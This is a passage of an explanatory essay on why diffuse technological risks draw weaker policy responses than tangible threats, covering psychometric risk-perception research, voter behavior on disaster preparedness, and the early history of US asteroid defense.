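# Why diffuse technological risks draw weaker policy responses than tangible physical threats

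## How people judge hazards: dread, visibility and unfamiliarity

Governments prepare for some dangers but mostly voice concern about others. Space agencies pay astronomers to search for asteroids, although asteroid strikes have killed hardly anyone in recorded history, while risks with much larger expected losses can go for decades with little more than reports and pledges. A common psychological explanation is that people act on threats they can picture and lose interest when the harm is slow or abstract. Psychologists have tested parts of this explanation in surveys since the 1970s and found support for some of it. But it doesn't explain why climate change, which is slow and diffuse, receives far more public money than asteroid defense.

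A tangible threat, such as an asteroid strike, has a physical agent, a place and a moment of harm that people can picture. A diffuse risk has causes, victims and timing that are spread out or unclear, so no single event shows all of it. Most dangers fall somewhere between these two extremes or move from one toward the other. Before a telescope detects an asteroid, policymakers can treat it only as a probability. A new virus may seem abstract one month and fill a hospital ward the next.

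A policy response can also be "weak" in several ways. Four measures cover most of them: government spending, binding law (duties that a court or regulator can enforce), standing capacity (staff, budget and equipment that exist before an emergency and remain after it), and tested capability (countermeasures that somebody has tried and seen work). The response to a danger can be strong on one measure and weak on another. For example, a country may spend heavily on a problem without legally obliging anyone to solve it, and a small office may hold the only countermeasure that anyone has tried.

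### Asking people what they fear

Research on how people judge hazards grew out of an argument about how safe a technology has to be. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to answer that question with accident and economic data. He assumed that society had by trial and error reached roughly the right balance between risks and benefits, so the data would reveal what risks people accept. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarizes his conclusions. Acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be some eight times as dangerous. The public also accepted voluntary risks, such as skiing, that were about a thousand times as great as the involuntary risks it would tolerate for the same benefit.

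Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about hazards instead of making the large assumption that society had already struck the right balance between risk and benefit. Their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, founded the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions that explain the ratings. The 76 participants, all from Oregon, were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their spouses. They rated 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food coloring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power.

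Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, following the original tasks as closely as they could. One group judged the benefits of the 30 items to society, and the other judged the risk of dying. Each person ranked the items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the benefit or risk. Both groups then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, needed to be lower or could be higher, and in the last two cases, by how many times.

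Finally, participants rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. The first six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, whether a person can avoid harm by skill or care, and whether the risk is new or old. The other three covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely death is if something goes wrong.

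### From nine scales to two

Each of the 30 hazards has mean ratings on nine scales, but many of these ratings are redundant. A hazard rated as new, for example, is usually also rated as delayed and poorly understood. This redundancy lets researchers condense the ratings, as the table shows for four hazards and six of the scales. The mean ratings come from Fox-Glassman and Weber, with the newness scale reversed so that a high number means new. The last two columns give simple scores calculated from those ratings.

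| Hazard | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed | New | Catastrophic | Dreaded | Fatal | Unknown score | Dread score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4.39 | 3.59 | 4.27 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.36 | 2.63 | 2.53 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 5.57 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| Food coloring | 5.65 | 5.04 | 3.93 | 2.56 | 2.06 | 2.60 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Bicycles | 3.14 | 2.22 | 1.58 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 3.42 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
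| Mean of all 30 hazards | 3.59 | 2.99 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 2.84 | 4.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.94 | | |

The dread score combines a hazard's ratings for catastrophe, dread and fatality. Nuclear power's catastrophe rating, 5.97, is 2.78 points above the average for all hazards. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of 1.13, which measures how widely the hazards spread around their average, gives 2.5. The same calculation gives 2.7 for dread and 1.6 for fatality, and the mean of the three is 2.3. The unknown score combines the other three scales in the same way. These two scores replace the six ratings, with nuclear power high on both and bicycles low on both. People dread aviation but feel they understand it, while they feel they don't understand food coloring but don't dread it.

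Averaging in this way makes sense only if the scales in each group move together, and mostly they do. Across the 30 hazards, dread correlates at 0.68 with catastrophe and at 0.75 with fatality, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Delay correlates at 0.77 with ignorance among those exposed. Scales from different groups are usually only weakly correlated. For example, dread and ignorance among those exposed correlate at −0.19.

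The researchers used factor analysis, which doesn't require grouping the scales by hand. It finds the weighted sum of all nine scales that accounts for as much of the variation among hazards as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. These sums are called factors, and a scale's loading is its correlation with one of them. In the 2013 data, ignorance among those exposed had a loading of 0.98 on the first factor and 0.03 on the second, while dread had loadings of −0.20 and 0.90. Each standardized scale contributes one unit of variance, for a total of nine. The first factor accounted for 4.23 units and the second for 3.31, together 84 percent, and a third would have added only 6 percent. Fatality loaded strongly on both factors, which the hand-made scores in the table don't show. Its loadings were −0.70 on the first and 0.67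 on the second, because the hazards people regard as deadliest are dreaded and also well understood.

The two factors still go by the names used in *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines lack of control, fear, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. Unknown risk combines being unobservable, new, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Slovic and colleagues mapped hazards on these two axes and placed nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology high on both. Microwave ovens, antibiotics and water chlorination were unknown but not dreaded. Nerve gas, dams, coal mining and commercial aviation were dreaded but known, and power mowers, bicycles and automobiles were neither dreaded nor unknown.

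The 1978 study separated dread from unfamiliarity less cleanly than later accounts suggest. Its main factor explained 59 percent of the variance and its second only 21 percent, and the researchers called them "Technological Risk" and "Severity". The dread scale loaded about equally on the two, at 0.67 and 0.60. Later surveys separated dread from unfamiliarity more cleanly. Hazards also change position on the map over time. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both axes; by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it more than any other. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat these shifts as rough impressions because neither sample was large enough for a statistical comparison.

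### Dread and the wish for regulation

Of the two dimensions, dread risk is the one linked to demand for action. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier laypeople considered it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favored strict regulation to achieve this. Experts' judgments instead tracked expected annual deaths. Laypeople could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, so ignorance alone does not explain the difference. Their concept of risk was broader and included catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

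People do not seem to ignore a risk just because they cannot see it. The features that make a risk diffuse, such as delayed effects and unobservable causes, belong mostly to unknown risk, which predicts what people want regulated less well than dread does. Both tangible and diffuse risks can evoke dread. Radiation is invisible and its cancers take years to appear, yet nuclear power ranks highest for dread. In the 2013 data, a hazard's perceived risk was about 4.4 points higher for each additional unit of dread risk and about 4.5 points lower for each additional unit of unknown risk. A diffuse risk can therefore alarm people if they associate it with catastrophe or a loss of control, but unfamiliarity alone does not seem to be enough.

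The hazards people see as riskiest are not always the ones they most want made safer. In 1978, perceived risk across the 30 hazards correlated at 0.75 and 0.66 (in the two groups of raters) with how much safer people wanted things to be. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, yet the average answer was to leave that risk about where it was. For motor vehicles, rated 50, the average answer was to make them five to eight times safer.

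This result may be unreliable, because the sample was small and the question was so hard that, after a pilot, the researchers split it into blocks to let people rest. The same respondents on average wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, which looks more like noise than a considered demand. The change may also be real, since many of the 30 risks had fallen in the meantime, and two thirds of all the judgments in 2013 were that the present level was acceptable, against 40 percent in 1978. Either way, there has been little evidence on whether perceived risk leads to support for a policy. Johnson and Kim point out in *COVID-19 risk perception measures* that until recently researchers rarely tested whether the separate dimensions of risk perception predict behavior or support for policies.

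### Three Mile Island and signal value

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and experts expected few if any cancers later. Regulation still became stricter, operators around the world ran their reactors less, and new reactors became more expensive to build.

Analysts of the period calculated the social cost of an accident as N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is an exponent that many of them set above 1. An exponent above 1 expresses the common view that a single large disaster is worse than many small ones. If α is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000, while a hundred accidents that kill one person each count as 100 in total. The formula is useless for Three Mile Island because the accident caused no deaths, so its social cost would be zero with any positive exponent.

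Slovic and colleagues proposed that people's reactions to an accident also depend on the information it carries. An accident's signal value is how far people take it as a warning of worse to come, whatever its death toll. People learn nothing about buses when one skids on ice, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car casts doubt on every car of that model. The team asked 21 women to rate ten hypothetical accidents, some of each kind, with varying numbers of dead. Their ratings of grief and suffering followed the death toll. The number of dead made no difference to their ratings of how worried they would be, how many people ought to hear of the accident, and how much money should go into preventing another one, which instead followed the information the accident carried.

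In a second study, 78 students considered accidents that killed one or two people, for 30 hazards from all four quadrants of the map, and rated how far each accident would serve as a warning to society (its signal value). Signal value correlated at 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. Each dimension contributes something the other lacks. If they are independent, their squared correlations add up, which accounts for the combined figure (the square root of 0.34 + 0.50 is 0.92). Unfamiliarity had little effect on perceived risk, but it matters a great deal after an accident, presumably because people then wonder what else the engineers have failed to understand.

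Both samples were small and the accidents were imaginary, so the exact figures are not very reliable. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) built the idea into a wider framework to explain why events that experts call minor can cause strong public concern and large economic losses. Signal value is a property of accidents, so a diffuse risk that slowly changes averages may produce no separate accident for people to read as a warning, even if the risk is new and frightening.

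### Why a useful technology seems safer

People often don't judge a technology's risks and benefits separately, even though it can be both useful and dangerous. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge an activity or technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. The pattern held under two different ways of measuring it. They traced it to the person's overall evaluation of the activity or technology. For example, someone who broadly favors pesticides will probably rate them as both more useful and less harmful than someone who opposes them.

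According to the affect heuristic, people judge both the risk and the benefit of a hazard from a general feeling of liking or dislike. If so, the inverse relationship between the two judgments should grow stronger when people have less time to think, whereas it should weaken if it comes from careful thought. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues put people under time pressure in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, and the inverse relationship grew stronger, as they had expected.

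The older surveys appear to conflict with this. Neither the 1978 study nor its 2013 rerun found a significant relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards. But in the rerun, one group judged risk and another judged benefit, and the analysis compared the two groups' averages. That comparison could easily miss a tendency for each person's view of risk to be tied to their own view of benefit. Not everyone has this tendency, either. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which some people were "polarized" in this way, while others readily saw the same activity as both very risky and very beneficial.

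If feeling does come first, good news about what a technology can do will make it seem safer, even though its dangers have not changed. A product that many people use and like would therefore seem safer than its record justifies. A hazard that benefits nobody, such as an asteroid or a virus, would not seem safer in this way.

### Disputes about the map

Most of these findings rest on average ratings, which can hide disagreement. If half the respondents rate a hazard 1 for dread and the other half rate it 7, its mean is 4, the same as for a hazard that everyone rates 4. When Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 individuals, the results supported the theory less strongly. Perceived risk and the wish to reduce it had correlated at 0.81 across hazards, but the average correlation among people judging the same hazard was 0.43. Dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or more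 for only 13 of the 30 hazards, and most of the other scales were almost unrelated to perceived risk.

Some of that drop comes from the method. Averaging many people's ratings cancels out careless answers, which remain in any one person's ratings. And if everybody dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do. Another research team avoided the second problem by choosing 367 people who were bound to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. The team found many of the familiar relationships again.

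In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that psychometric studies focus on individual psychology and ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears and which it overlooks. Their alternative, cultural theory, explains people's views of risk by the kind of society they want to live in. According to the theory, people who care most about equality are quick to see danger in big industry because it counts against institutions they already distrust. People who prize free enterprise play down the same hazards because taking them seriously would invite regulation. Those who value order and authority worry more about disorder and tend to trust official experts. In this account, dread arises from a group's conflicts with other groups. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas went further, arguing that disputes about risk are really about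 who has the right to decide and who has to bear the hazards.

Slovic and colleagues answered that knowledge of how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question. The psychometric map explains why the average person rates nuclear power as riskier than bicycles. It explains little about why two neighbors who read the same newspaper disagree about nuclear power, because averaging removes the differences between people. Cultural theory is strongest at explaining such disagreements, which may matter more than the average view for a policy that needs a majority.

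Two dimensions may not be enough to describe how people judge hazards. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, asked 125 laypeople about 83 hazards to the natural world, using 39 attributes, and needed six factors to describe the answers. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine classic measures to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The core measures of each dimension always grouped together: catastrophe, dread and fatality in one, and being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists in the other. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four subjects.

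Perceptions of a single hazard can also change substantially over time, as they have for vaccines. The 1978 respondents gave vaccination low scores on both dimensions. Wong and Yang (2023), in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines*, surveyed 1,025 Americans in August 2021 and found that views of the COVID-19 vaccines fit a trend toward seeing vaccines as more dreaded and less familiar. The 2013 rerun had already found that trend, although its respondents thought that science understood the risks of vaccination fairly well.

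The largest challenge to the distinction between dread and unfamiliarity comes from a study of many more hazards. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, compiled the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. About 1,500 people rated how risky the items were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine scales. Two dimensions again captured almost 80 percent of the variation, but the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Being new and being unknown were tied to the first dimension at least as closely as to the second, so dread and unfamiliarity were largely no longer separate. This may be partly because the list ranges from harmless things to war and murder, so a general sense of how bad something is hides finer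 distinctions.

Hussain and colleagues then asked whether the nine scales were needed at all, since researchers choose the scales and may leave out a quality that matters to the public. They tried predicting perceived risk from word embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. A computer program derives it from the words that appear with that word, either in billions of words of text or in free associations, the first words that come to people's minds when they see a cue. The team fitted each model to part of the list and tested it on the rest. The nine scales explained 82 percent of the differences in perceived risk. The best combination of text and associations explained 79 percent, a statistical tie, without any ratings on the nine scales. Adding the associations to the nine scales raised the figure to 91 percent. Much of what the scales had missed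 was related to emotion and to how common a word is.

The new models also cover text that rating scales cannot. Of about 15,000 BBC headlines, fewer than 1 percent contained a word from the original list of 30 hazards and 65 percent contained one from the Basel list, while the embeddings covered all the headlines. The models share some limits with the earlier studies. They still predict average risk ratings, here from native speakers of English who saw a word or two without any context. A person may rate "asteroid" as terrifying in such a survey without having thought about asteroids for years.

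## Why worry often fails to become action

Survey respondents rate how bad a hazard is after researchers name it. In daily life, people have to think of a danger without being prompted before they can worry about it. For that worry to influence policy, they also have to consider the danger likely enough to matter, rank it above their other problems, and vote for politicians who deal with it. A danger that frightens people in a survey can fail to lead to action at any of these steps.

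### Memory and experience

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, usually works because common things tend to be easy to remember. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes a 1978 study in which it misled people. They judged that accidents kill about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths that two newspapers reported and found that people's errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the papers' selective coverage.

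Recent events also influence people more than older ones. Sunstein notes in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade.

Memory is an especially poor guide to rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had students choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half had to infer them from results shown one at a time on a computer, and could sample as long as they liked before choosing. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who sampled. The samplers typically stopped after about seven draws from each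 gamble, which leaves a 48 percent chance (0.9^7) of never having seen the large loss.

Many disasters are very rare. If a hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking each year, the chance that it won't strike in 50 years is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent. If a hundred people each spent 50 years in a different place with this hazard, about 95 would never see it and could conclude that there is no risk. The other five could conclude that it strikes about once every 50 years, which overstates the risk twentyfold. Every estimate would be far off, even though their average would be about right.

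Places can learn from each other when disasters are local. If 1,000 towns each face an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year, it strikes one town in an average year, and people in the others can read about it. When a hazard threatens the whole planet at once, no town can learn from another's disaster, because they all go through the same uneventful years.

Reading about a danger doesn't always make up for a lack of experience, either. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) argued that people know climate change mostly from statistics, which arouse little of the fear that moves people to protect themselves. Reading the odds did make students in the gambling experiment more cautious, but they had no other information. People who read about climate change have also lived through years of mostly ordinary weather, and that experience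 probably outweighs the statistics.

Experience can mislead people even about hazards they know well. Yudkowsky quotes 1962 research describing residents of flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience", because they prepared for floods no larger than recent ones. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare flood that gets through then does so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

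### Probability neglect and numbing

Once a danger comes to mind, strong feelings can distort how people weigh it. Sunstein argues that frightened people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser told law students that arsenic in their drinking water could cause cancer, and asked what they would pay to remove the danger. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. Students offered more to remove the larger risk when the cancer death was described unemotionally, but about the same for either risk when the description was gruesome.

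Worry of this kind can lead to too much action. In the 1970s, chemicals from an old waste dump seeped into homes at Love Canal, a community in Niagara Falls, New York. After a national outcry, the federal government relocated the residents and spent huge sums cleaning up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues argue that the money could have reduced risk far more elsewhere, since there was no conclusive evidence that the waste had caused lasting illness.

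Neglect of probability can also produce indifference. Sunstein points out that people may treat a risk as nonexistent even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial. Berger and colleagues add a related error, consequence neglect, in which people notice that the odds are tiny and ignore the size of the loss. Their example is an asteroid like the one that may have wiped out the dinosaurs, for which they quote yearly odds between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. If such an impact killed all 8 billion people alive, those odds would mean an average of 80 to 160 deaths a year, which is small compared with road deaths but large enough to justify some spending.

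Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability still affect people's choices, though by less than standard theory predicts. People also pay more attention to the odds when they can see how much money or time a precaution takes. Frequent flyers, for example, are less willing than other travelers to spend money and wait longer to reduce a very small risk of an air disaster.

Psychic numbing is the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of people in danger. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) lists it among the reasons people neglect threats to civilization. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000.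 When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, so the implied value of each life fell from about $1,100 to $100. By this standard, a program against a danger to everyone on Earth would have to save an enormous number of people to seem worthwhile.

### From concern to priority

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue, while issue salience is how high they rank it among the problems they want solved. People can worry about dozens of dangers at once, but they have to choose among them when they rank problems or cast their one vote. If concern is high and salience is low, politicians have little reason to act, because few votes depend on the issue.

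Salience can rise quickly after a focusing event, one that is sudden and visible and puts a problem on the political agenda. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, give an example from California. In January 2005 experts called the Central Valley's weak levees a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67 percent in Los Angeles County and 56 percent in more conservative Orange County, although most of the money would go elsewhere. Supporters cited Katrina as the lesson in their ballot argument.

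Public concern may fade after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as the top concern. The two polls asked different questions, and more people will place an item in their top two than first, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Protection projects can also slow down. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina hit.

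Most disasters don't have even this temporary effect on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that US counties with heavier disaster damage received significantly more relief spending but not significantly more preparedness spending. Diffuse risks may never produce a focusing event.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra mainly asked whether politicians gain votes by preparing for disasters. They combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For each county, they related the vote share of the president's party to what the government had spent there over the previous three years. Their model controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each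 election year, disaster damage, and the party's previous result in the county.

Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect. The gain from relief came entirely from direct payments to individuals, while relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes. This may partly explain why preparedness goes unrewarded, but only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to test the explanation.

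Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle. The total rose to about $15 when they included later years and deducted for interest and the wear of structures such as levees. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for past projects, and further projects would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

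Simple short-sightedness doesn't seem to explain the voting pattern, since relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over all three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit is unlikely to be the main reason. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, meaning that they are unwilling to pay for protection before a disaster.

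*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes that conclusion because election results don't measure what voters want. In a 2021 survey that asked 2,932 American adults directly, 69 percent would put prevention before relief, and 20 percent would do the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The preference held up against counterarguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief. The equivalent figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55.

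Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a new levee gets little coverage. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

The survey and the election results are compatible if many voters support prevention but few have it in mind when they choose a president. A survey question brings prevention to people's attention, whereas a presidential election involves many other issues. Ballot measures also present the issue on its own, and Gilens and colleagues found that those on disaster prevention pass about as often as others.

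### The tragedy of the uncommons

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) combines several of these mechanisms into an argument about the rarest catastrophes. Its title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each gain by taking more and together ruin it. Societies can learn from such losses and agree on limits.

Wiener argues that this kind of learning fails when a catastrophe is both very rare and very large. Nobody has experienced one, so no examples come to mind, which Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic. There are so many possible victims that people become numb to them. The threat of lawsuits or punishment doesn't deter those who create the risk, because the catastrophe might wipe out the courts too. And a society cannot learn by trial and error if the first error might destroy it. Wiener concludes that the inability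 to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, makes these risks the best case for precaution. He also warns that precautions need careful analysis, since a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

The public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced and remembers vividly. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, a claim that can be tested.

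The main objection to Wiener's premise about unavailability is that some dangers alarm people who have never experienced them. Americans dread nuclear power more than other hazards, though very few have lived near a reactor accident. Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), explain how such alarm can spread. People adopt a belief partly because others seem to hold it and partly because they fear disapproval for disagreeing, and activists can start the process by publicizing a danger. Fiction and news coverage can also make an event easy to picture before it has ever happened. The premise is too strong as a general rule, but Wiener's points about deterrence and trial and error would hold even if the public were terrified.

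### Beliefs about the end of the world

Many people believe the world will end in their lifetime. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. According to Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end before they died. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so the share in the whole population may differ somewhat.

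The survey measured how soon people expected the end of the world, whether they thought it would be caused by humans or a divine force, whether they expected it to be good or bad, and how much personal control they felt they had over it. Each person then considered one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were devoting 10 percent of US GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

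People who expected the world to end soon rated the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action, so they had not lost interest in the future. Those who expected a divine force to cause the end gave less support. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government intervention. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking. The team was puzzled that people who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action.

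Fear may therefore lead to action more readily when people believe action can change the outcome. However, the study is correlational, so favoring action may instead make people feel more in control. Its measure of support also includes martial law and revolution, and people who would accept those might have little interest in funding a new government office.

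## How the United States founded its asteroid defense program

The United States has a planetary defense program, even though asteroids should be easy for a government to ignore. Nobody has lived through a catastrophic impact, and preparing for disasters seems to win few votes. Planetary defense means finding and tracking near-Earth objects (NEOs), deflecting one if necessary, and preparing for an impact. NEOs are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. The program took about 35 years to grow from a workshop into an office that pays for its own spacecraft, and for much of that time the scientific case for it hardly changed.

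### From the dinosaurs to a request from Congress

A few astronomers understood the danger long before anyone proposed doing something about it. In 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, using the first three that astronomers had seen come near it. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out what people could do if the asteroid Icarus were on a collision course. The study led to nothing further, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who sat on several early panels on the subject.

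Wide public interest began in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed off the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. Their evidence was a layer of rock in Italy rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. In July 1981 NASA held a workshop on the impact hazard in Snowmass, Colorado. A panel of NASA's outside advisers had suggested the subject at a retreat in June 1980, and Chapman, who attended the workshop, knows of no evidence that the theory prompted it. The theory probably had more influence on the public, who otherwise had no example of the danger.

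The workshop did not produce a program, and a summary of its conclusions reached general readers only in 1989, in a book by Chapman and the NASA astronomer David Morrison. In March of that year, asteroid 1989FC passed close to the Earth. NASA's *Introduction* to the report that eventually followed describes how this near miss brought the issue to Congress. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society of aerospace engineers, recommended studies of how to find more near-Earth asteroids and how to stop one. It took these recommendations to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, where Representative George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree, became the issue's strongest supporter.

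In September 1990 the committee used a NASA authorization bill to direct the agency to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. It reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". The engineers had used the near miss to ask for something that cost Congress very little.

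### The Spaceguard plan

The detection workshop's 24 members, from four continents, met three times in 1991. Their report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in January 1992 and was named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. They estimated that about 2,000 asteroids more than 1 km across crossed the Earth's orbit, and that astronomers had found fewer than 10 percent of them. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth less than once in 100,000 years on average, but the impact could damage the environment of the whole planet. According to the report's chapter *History and Current Programs*, the worldwide search for near-Earth objects amounted to fewer than a dozen full-time workers. At their pace, a nearly complete census would have taken centuries.

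Astronomers have many chances to find a large asteroid, because its orbit brings it near the Earth every few years and a telescope with a mirror 2 to 3 meters wide can detect it from 200 million km away. Once they know its orbit, they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the coming decades. The workshop proposed six new telescopes that would together scan 6,000 square degrees a month, about a seventh of the sky. It calculated that in 25 years they would find 91 percent of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 1 km wide.

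Each telescope would cost $8 million with its detectors and computers. A coordinating center would cost another $2 million, bringing the total to $50 million. The report estimates running costs at $10 to 15 million a year in its conclusions, but at $8 to 10 million in its more detailed cost section. Other countries would share the expense, and the proposed budget for NASA's part was $47 million for 1993 through 2000.

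A survey can replace a probability with a list of asteroids whose orbits are known. The workshop participants thought the survey would most likely show that no large asteroid would hit the Earth within a century. If one were on course to hit, there would be at least several decades to deflect it. So the survey would either turn a diffuse risk into a tangible threat with a date or show that most of the risk did not exist.

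Nobody built the six telescopes.

### Dealing with ridicule

Asteroid defense sounded silly to many people in the early 1990s. Time's *Look Out* said the two workshops' proposals had "the ring of science fiction" but were closer to reality than most people realized. Brown expected other members of Congress to react the same way at a House hearing on March 24, 1993. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) reprints his opening statement.

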